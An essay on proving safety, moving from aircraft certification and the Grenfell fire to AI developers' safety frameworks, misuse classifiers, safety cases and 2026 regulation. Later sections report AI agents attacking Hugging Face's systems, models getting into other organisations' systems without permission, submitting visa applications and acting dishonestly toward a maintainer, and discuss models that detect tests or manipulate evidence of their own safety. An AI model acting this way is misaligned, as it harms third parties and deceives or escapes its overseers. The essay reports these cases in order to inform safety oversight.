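In aviation, the most important step in a safety assessment can be deciding how bad a failure would be, which the maker does before any calculation. Engineers commonly aim for a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. Classifying a failure as "major" instead of "catastrophic" therefore allows it to be 10,000 times more likely, and lets the maker rely on one part where it would otherwise need a backup.

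The rating often depends on what the pilots will do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, warned about this in its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006). The board reviewed four crashes between 1994 and 2001 that had raised doubts about certification. They were a sixth of the fatal accidents on American airlines in that period but caused about 60% of the deaths. In one of them, a pilot's repeated rudder movements overloaded the tail until it broke off. The board judged certification sound overall, but found that safety assessments neglected failures in how people and systems interact. It also found no adequate process for checking a maker's assumptions against later experience.

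Boeing won certification for the 737 MAX about a decade later. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically when this happened. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened in Ethiopia, killing 157.

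Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests for the rating left out the alarms a broken sensor would set off. The Lion Air crew had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings while the nose kept dropping.

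Boeing also changed the software after first assessing it. Originally MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing decided that this did not alter the rating. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers did not.

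Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the checking. Regulators have delegated work in this way since at least the time of the Comet. The FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to review every part of an airliner, and a company's engineers usually know the design best. But they also depend on the company for their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. With MCAS, Boeing chose the assumption about pilots, its own employees approved the assessment, and the FAA's engineers lacked the facts they needed to object.

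After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. It left the aircraft in service while Boeing rewrote the software, and ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond. Safety in the meantime therefore depended on pilots reacting quickly, as Boeing had wrongly assumed they would. As with the Comet, the burden of proof had moved to anyone who wanted the aircraft grounded. The FAA grounded it three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

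### What aircraft makers must show now

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Aircraft makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an airliner's controls without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The FAA may not delegate the review of a new and critical design feature until it has checked the maker's assumptions about human behaviour. The law also made it illegal for a company's managers to unduly pressure employees who act for the FAA.

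Congress told the FAA to write rules requiring a new safety assessment of every significant change to an existing design, using realistic reaction times for pilots. The maker would have to update the assessment if the design changed again, and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. On the MAX, such an update would have shown the certification engineers the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

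The law was less strict about existing designs. It barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking warnings to the crew. Two further versions of the 737 MAX were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the MAX fleet.

The FAA rule on system safety assessments, in force since 26 September 2024, came mostly from older concerns. Advisory groups had worked on it since the 1990s, and it responds to NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014. It deals mainly with latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen.

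Suppose that a part fails once in 10 million flight hours, and that its hidden backup is out of action 1% of the time. The chance of losing both is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But at any moment one aircraft in 100 is a single failure away from disaster. Under the new rule, where two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the maker has to show three things:

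- adding another layer of protection would be impractical;
- once the hidden failure has occurred, the chance of the second is still remote;
- the chance that the hidden failure is already present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The backup in this example would fail the last test. A maker could pass the test by having mechanics check the backup more often, and the rule makes such checks a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance. Makers must also assess how a system failure could affect the structure's strength, a subject close to one of the NTSB's complaints in 2006.

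These requirements apply only to failures that the maker has rated catastrophic. If Boeing had assessed MCAS under the 2024 rule and still rated its failure major, the requirements for double failures would not have applied. The FAA's check under the 2020 law on assumptions about how pilots respond therefore addresses the MAX crashes more directly, but it depends on FAA staff being able to tell when an assumed response time of four seconds is unrealistic.

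### Certificates for a different wall

The paperwork for Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, described different products and combinations from those the builders put on the wall. A fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen on 14 June 2017, spread to the outside of the building and climbed to the roof in about 20 minutes. It killed 72 people. In a refurbishment finished the year before, contractors had covered the tower with plastic foam insulation and then thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, which burns fiercely.

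English guidance gave builders more than one way to show that such a wall was acceptable. They could rely on small tests of the separate products, including a test of how a panel's surface behaved in a fire. An aluminium face could do well in that test while shielding the plastic behind it. Or they could have a laboratory build a complete wall at least eight metres high and set a fire at its base. The result was valid only for the same combination of materials, fixed in the same way.

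The panel maker, Arconic, sold its product either as flat sheets for riveting or folded into "cassettes" that hung from rails. The cassettes did far worse in fire tests in 2004 and 2005. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024, found that Arconic had kept those results from the body that certified the panels. The certificate covered the panel without warning about the cassettes, which the contractors at Grenfell used.

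Celotex, which made most of the insulation, failed the large wall test in early 2014. It passed a few months later with cement-based outer panels on the wall and fire-resistant boards hidden near the temperature sensors. Its marketing did not mention the boards. Even a pass without the boards would have shown only that the insulation was acceptable behind cement-based panels, which are very different from panels filled with polyethylene.

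The inquiry accused the manufacturers of "systematic dishonesty". But the people responsible for the building could have found the problem without uncovering the deception if they had asked for a test of the planned wall. The project's fire engineers wrote that the work would not make fire spread worse on the outside, and that a later version of their report would confirm this, but they never produced that version. The council's building inspectors still issued a completion certificate.

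In 2001, the government also saw panels with the same kind of core burn violently in a large test it had commissioned, but it neither published the result nor tightened the rules. Weeks after the Grenfell fire, it ran more large wall tests. Walls with polyethylene-cored panels failed even when the insulation behind them was mineral wool, which does not burn.

In 2018 ministers banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats in England. This prescriptive rule removes the need to judge most such tests. Parliament added goal-setting duties in the Building Safety Act 2022. Developers of tall residential buildings now need a regulator's approval before construction starts, and those responsible for occupied buildings must prepare a safety case report.

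### The record of airline flying

All four disasters are cases where proof failed, so they don't show how often it works. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, enough to measure a trend. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This is a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

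Certification deserves some of the credit for aviation's safety. In the 2006 report that criticised safety assessments, the NTSB also said that the FAA's certification process had contributed significantly to one of the safest periods in commercial aviation. A manufacturer that has to show how its aircraft survives a burst engine or a growing crack will probably design a better aircraft than a manufacturer that doesn't have to.

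But the timing does not show that any single rule made flying safer. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the risk has roughly halved every decade since the 1960s. One of the smaller improvements came in the decade after the FAA adopted the 10⁻⁹ target, when the risk fell from 1 in 750,000 (1978–87) to 1 in 1.3 million (1988–97). This is weak evidence against the target, because airlines keep aircraft for decades and older designs did not have to meet it, but it does suggest that much else was reducing the risk. Over the same years, airlines adopted jet engines that rarely failed, better flight simulators, and warning systems for high ground and other aircraft. They also trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and investigators published the causes of accidents so that others could avoid them.

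Certification does not explain the differences between countries as easily. In 2018–22 the risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times the risk in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, whose makers gave the same evidence to the same regulators. Most of the gap must come from what happens after approval, including maintenance, pilot training, air traffic control and how closely governments supervise their airlines.

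## What AI developers assert and what they argue, 2023–2026

An American company doesn't need anything like an aircraft's type certificate to release an AI model. Instead, the leading developers publish their own rules, which researchers call frontier safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and the mitigations it will apply if a model has them.

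Developers typically commit to applying certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had implemented stricter safeguards and assessed the model again.

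The idea dates from 2023. One of the people who developed it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they wanted to make developers work urgently on mitigations. If a company had declared that training a certain kind of model was unsafe without certain protections, it would have a reason to get those protections ready. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it could not implement adequate mitigations before its models reached the next level.

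At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many more companies promised to publish frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025, but six others that had made the promise had not. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks.

### Four claims about one safeguard

A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks any that look dangerous, such as those seeking or giving help with biological weapons. As with the fire pump, "we have a classifier" may mean that it exists, that it runs as designed, that it works under test, or that it lowers the risk enough in real use. A developer's framework is a set of promises, so by itself it is evidence only of what the developer intends to do about each of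 these claims.

Anthropic makes the firmest commitment to particular safeguards. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, controls on who may bypass them, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. OpenAI lists only "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind describes measures that its response "may include", according to Stelling and colleagues.

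None of the three companies offers much evidence that its safeguards run as designed. Anthropic will commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. OpenAI decides for itself whether to have outsiders check its misuse safeguards, and Google DeepMind's framework doesn't describe any outside checks. Independent checks would be useful because developers do not always keep their promises. Elon Musk's xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but in 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually publish such results.

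All three companies plan to test whether their safeguards work. OpenAI's staff write "Safeguards Reports" on how well these perform. Google DeepMind has an internal process for evaluating the "effectiveness and limitations" of its mitigations. Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding weaknesses than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. But none of the three frameworks sets a numerical pass mark for misuse safeguards, as aviation rules do when they give an aircraft maker 90 seconds to evacuate a full cabin.

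The companies are vaguest about how much risk may remain. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI managers judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and company leaders make the final decision. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the level of assurance required was very unclear. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds where it sees a "heightened risk of severe harm", but doesn't define those words. It justifies its protections against theft better, by linking each level of security to what someone could do with a stolen model.

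Anthropic's standard is more specific. The company thinks a developer should make "a strong argument" that using or stealing its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known types of weapons but does not guarantee it. The argument has to appear in separate reports.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may".

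Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

Companies scored especially low on efficacy. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeeding, and none scored above 25% for showing that these safeguards met its own thresholds. The median score was 6% for processes meant to show that a model will not escape its developer's control.

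A developer could easily run the 299 trials needed to test a 1% limit. It is much harder to make the trials resemble a determined attacker's efforts. That difficulty may be a good reason to distrust a numerical target, but a developer that avoids numbers still has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

Stelling and colleagues did not grade the reports that developers publish on individual models, which contain many of the developers' test results. They also graded whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a company could raise its score with the kind of "paper safety" that safety engineers warn about. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta scored 21% here, slightly more than Google DeepMind, while another group of graders, AI Lab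 Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The finding that no company's framework showed its safeguards to be sufficient is more reliable, because it does not depend on how the graders weighted the criteria.

A larger group of experts also found little evidence of how well safeguards work in practice. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) blamed this partly on the speed of development, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. The next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that most risk management was still voluntary and that reliable testing before release had become harder. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

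### Test results, risk reports and a withheld model

Developers have begun to publish more of the evidence missing from their frameworks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant OpenAI needed stronger safeguards.

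Two days later OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests. OpenAI had tested how well the model resisted attempts to get past its safeguards, in fixed tests and over several turns of conversation, and whether it obeyed restrictions on its actions. The report also covers evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. Such evidence can help show whether safeguards work in tests, but to show that they lower the risk enough, a developer also has to connect the results to what would happen in real use.

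Anthropic now promises to make that connection in Risk Reports, which it will publish every three to six months. In each report it must describe its safeguards and discuss how effective they are, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This resembles a safety case, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. The Ministry of Defence was in a similar position when it judged the safety case for its own Nimrods. If Anthropic's argument relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and an outside trust that helps govern the company must also approve it.

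Anthropic has strict rules for choosing outside reviewers of these reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive an almost complete text and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic has to use them only if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model above a very high threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The threshold is met when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research.

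On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

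A delay costs money and gives competitors time, so it is better evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously than a published passing result would be. But catching one unsatisfactory model does not show how many others the tests would miss. Outsiders also can't judge how demanding the standard is, and OpenAI can lower it. If the company had decided to release the model anyway, no American regulator would have had a duty to examine the evidence first.

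### A safety case for misuse safeguards

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Joshua Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could use test results to estimate risk. They imagine a company whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm. The company claims that its safeguards keep this risk low. For evidence, it hires a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, and estimates how much effort they need to evade the safeguards. It then puts this estimate into a mathematical model of how far the extra effort would discourage real attackers.

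A simplified example with invented figures shows how such an argument works. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out a certain kind of attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the assistant's full help. The red team needs about 100 hours to get past the safeguards and obtain that help, and the company estimates that 95% of attackers would give up sooner and try without AI.

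- Attacks without AI: 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a year
- Attacks with the assistant but no safeguards: 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 a year
- Attacks with the assistant and safeguards: (950 ÷ 10,000) + (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.145 a year

The safeguards reduce the number of attacks the assistant adds from 0.9 a year to 0.045, or about one every 22 years, which removes 95% of the added risk. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how many people such an attack would kill and how much the assistant benefits everyone else, so somebody still has to set a limit.

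The red team's 100 hours mean little without the estimate that 95% of attackers would give up. That estimate is the weakest part of the argument because nobody can run a trial on would-be terrorists. The company could study how quickly ordinary criminals abandon difficult methods, but people planning a massacre may be more patient.

The estimate can also go out of date suddenly. If one attacker finds a way past the safeguards and shares it, the others no longer need 100 hours. If half of them now persist, the assistant adds 0.45 attacks a year, ten times as many as before, even though the safeguards have not changed. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep updating the estimate after release, so that it can respond quickly when evasion becomes easier.

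The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so the paper provides a method but no evidence about any real product. Unlike a list of test results, the method lets a critic see which assumption to challenge.

### Why older kinds of proof transfer badly

Attackers look for weaknesses that testers missed. Bengio and colleagues report that, by AI companies' own figures for models released up to July 2025, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could get past defences against one kind of attack about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have succeeded about 7% of the time. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards stopped 93% of attempts, even though an attacker with 50 attempts would have succeeded about 97% of the time.

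Developers respond by adding layers, as reactor designers and aircraft makers did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes containing models during research, monitoring them closely when the company's own staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. Suppose that three layers each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in 50 exploits a weakness that all three share, at least 20 times as many get through. Makers of hydraulic systems faced a similar problem, because a burst engine disc could cut all three pipes where they ran together, but AI developers also face attackers who deliberately look for shared weaknesses.

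Evidence about AI can also go out of date quickly. The FAA can certify an airliner and expect airlines to fly much the same design for decades. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after the date on the previous model's system card. A new model may have new abilities, and tests of a safeguard on the old one may not apply to it. Even without a new model, a safeguard may not last if users can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then modify the model without the developer's oversight, and Bengio and colleagues judged that protections against such modification were immature.

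A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on models that reason about the test itself or only pretend to share their developer's aims. Anthropic writes in its policy that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that a deceptive system could then manipulate the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence at that point but has not yet specified what would meet them.

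The largest gap is the lack of past failures to learn from. Boiler insurers and aircraft regulators could work from records of real accidents, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI, so analysts have to guess at the figures they most need. Stelling and colleagues add that some possible harms could be global or irreversible, so developers can't count on learning gradually from accidents as other industries did.

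### What safety engineers offer

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, accept that many of the field's quantitative methods will work poorly for AI, but they think its way of organising an argument can still help. A developer should identify each hazard, remove it if possible, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. It should then record what risk remains and who has accepted it.

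They apply this to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A model learns some of this knowledge from its training text, and there is too much text for the developer to remove all such knowledge. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also has the model reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

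Feakins and colleagues set out the whole argument in a diagram. The top claim is that the AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Two dangerous events appear below it, one involving weapons and the other a model that deceives its developers about its aims. For each event, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each step. They criticise an earlier AI safety case for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why that evidence was enough.

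Their approach helps most with models that recognise when they are being tested. A developer's record of removing dangerous material from the training data is evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves during tests. Bengio and colleagues found such filtering promising against complex dangers such as help with weapons, though developers cannot easily be sure they have removed everything.

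The approach does not provide the missing numbers. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the calculated harm would seem to be infinite. They suggest using the ALARP principle to avoid this, but no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

Even for smaller harms, applying ALARP requires an estimate of how well a safety measure works. OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the monitoring is worthwhile or whether OpenAI should do twice as much.

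Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues, answering Greenblatt and other critics, reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. A good safety case does work this way, although the Nimrod's did not.

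### Why developers stop short of proof

Anthropic says it does not promise more partly because the science is immature. It writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which mitigations will be enough. The obstacles above make this believable, but uncertainty does not have to favour the developer. When the Atomic Energy Commission was uncertain about emergency cooling, it made reactor owners assume something close to the worst.

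Developers also have reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses could help attackers, and an account of how a company trains its models could help competitors. Anthropic may remove both kinds of detail from its public Risk Reports, though it promises to disclose that it has done so. These risks are a good reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason not to show the evidence to a regulator in confidence. Drug companies, for example, include trade secrets in their applications to the FDA.

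Lawyers may also prefer vague promises, because if a company commits to a specific standard, others can show when it falls short. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may increase a company's liability, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

Competition has had the clearest effect on the frameworks. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

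This is a reason not to pause alone, but it is a weaker reason not to publish evidence, because a company gives up much less by publishing than by pausing. However, a company that published an honest estimate of a high risk would find it harder to justify going ahead. Anthropic partly accepts that difficulty in its new policy by promising to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if it thinks competitors' models make its own contribution small.

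*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) calls for all developers to be required to show that they have adequate safeguards each time they reach an agreed limit, before they go further. OpenAI also said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this hurt its competitive position. American aviation companies likewise asked for safety rules in the 1920s, which led to a certificate that the government could refuse to issue. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or said what evidence would be enough to pass.

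## Incidents and governments as pressure on AI developers

OpenAI has asked for a shared safety check, but only governments can make one compulsory for every developer. In older industries, governments usually acted after people died. Yet many deadly accidents led to no change in the rules, and political scientists have studied why a few did.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called influential incidents focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. They harm a particular place or group, or reveal that it could suffer greater harm. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's influence depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for better protection after earthquakes, but hurricanes had few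 such advocates despite the damage they did. Congress had been arguing for more than ten years about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in 1989. The spill killed nobody, but television viewers saw birds and otters covered in oil, and Congress passed a law the following year.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin argue that the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths did not produce the 1938 drug law by themselves. Officials and campaigners had to persuade people that the cause was a gap in the law as well as a careless company, and they already had a bill that could fill the gap. Many of the victims were children, and a mother in Tulsa wrote to President Roosevelt about the death of her six-year-old daughter.

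A disaster is therefore more likely to change a rule if a proposal is ready and people can picture a victim and identify a fault. Most of the cases in other industries fit this pattern. The thalidomide disaster rescued a bill that was already in Congress. British engineers had known for 14 years how to build automatic brakes when they became compulsory after the Armagh crash. The British government had seen dangerous wall panels burn in a test in 2001, but it banned them from new tall blocks of flats only after the Grenfell Tower fire.

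The dispute over reactor cooling is the main exception, because American rules changed without any victims. But in that case citizens' groups could put pressure on utilities by contesting reactor licences, which caused costly delays. AI developers don't face that pressure in the United States, because their models don't need a licence.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents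 might take over much of the internet's computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other developers had similar but less severe incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm and published an investigation in October. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct seriously dishonest.

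OpenAI and the US government both responded quickly to incidents involving AI models. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In October, an AI task force set up by the Trump administration took its first action. A State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* said that a model under test at Anthropic had prompted the action by submitting visa applications.

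These incidents met only some of the conditions for changing a rule. Several proposals were ready. But there was no victim most people could picture, and a company with a compromised server attracts much less sympathy than a poisoned child. The public also learned of the incidents in pieces, mostly from the developers, rather than all at once, as with a plane crash.

The incident had an identifiable fault, but it suggested a narrow remedy. If a model escapes from a test, the obvious answer is to build better test environments and monitor them. A legislator could accept that answer without asking whether the developer's other safeguards work, such as those against biological weapons. Amodei wants people to treat the Hugging Face incident as a near miss that could have happened to any developer. But near misses have often failed to change behaviour. A hot-air duct burst on a Nimrod aircraft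 nearly two years before the fatal fire, and the Nimrod safety case still rated the danger tolerable.

Most of the incidents also happened during testing, before developers released the models. A rule requiring proof only before release, as drug law does before sale, would have applied too late to prevent them. British reactor licensing is a closer precedent, because operators needed consent for dangerous steps along the way, such as loading fuel.

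### What the European rules require

Governments began regulating the most capable models before the summer of 2026. Such laws can require a plan, a disclosure, a test, or an argument that the mitigations are good enough. Only the argument comes close to demonstrating safety, and only if someone has the power to reject it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market or society at large, and to test the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. Those that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

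Developers that follow the code's chapter on safety and security produce all four kinds of evidence. They write a plan, called a framework, then test each model and report on it to the EU's AI Office. The report must include a "detailed justification" of why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Developers also promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and to use safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them.

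This is very close to a safety case. The requirement to say when the argument would fail is especially useful, because it makes the developer look for weaknesses, as Leveson wanted engineers to do. In the misuse example where 95% of attackers give up, a developer might have to write that its argument fails if someone publishes an easy way past the safeguards.

It is weaker than the offshore system in two ways. The developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's general terms. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept the report before selling the model, whereas an oil company may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Even the American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to object before a drug could be sold.

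Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act once a model is on the market. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order further mitigations, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. This gives developers a strong reason to write reports that would hold up if investigated, but the Commission has to open an investigation first, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime.

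### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires plans and disclosures. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, reviews their adequacy before release, and uses outsiders to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations".

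The law requires a developer to "describe" its process and "comply with" that description, so a weak process is enough if the developer follows it. No official has to decide whether the mitigations are adequate, and none can stop a release because they are inadequate. But the law does turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a developer promises outside tests of its classifiers and then skips them, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty would still be small for a large company, since a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

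Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. This is stricter than the American drug law of 1912, under which a seller of a useless cure could escape liability by sincerely believing it worked. Here, a court could also examine the developer's grounds for a sincere belief.

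New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". To defend a release, a developer would have needed an argument about how well its safeguards worked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the changes removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Like California's law, the revised act centres on a published framework and incident reports. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

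Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation and says Anthropic supported all three. He explains that when nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, detailed safety rules might have missed the most important ones, while disclosure would produce evidence for later laws.

Disclosure can also help prompt such laws. A boiler explosion was impossible to hide, but the public may never hear of an AI incident unless someone has to report it. If developers report a hundred small incidents with the same cause, legislators may be able to identify the fault before it leads to a disaster. HSE's database of offshore gas leaks served a similar purpose.

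### Voluntary reviews and stalled bills in Washington

The federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on reviewing new models before release because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. He signed a weaker version in June. It cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to PPC Land.

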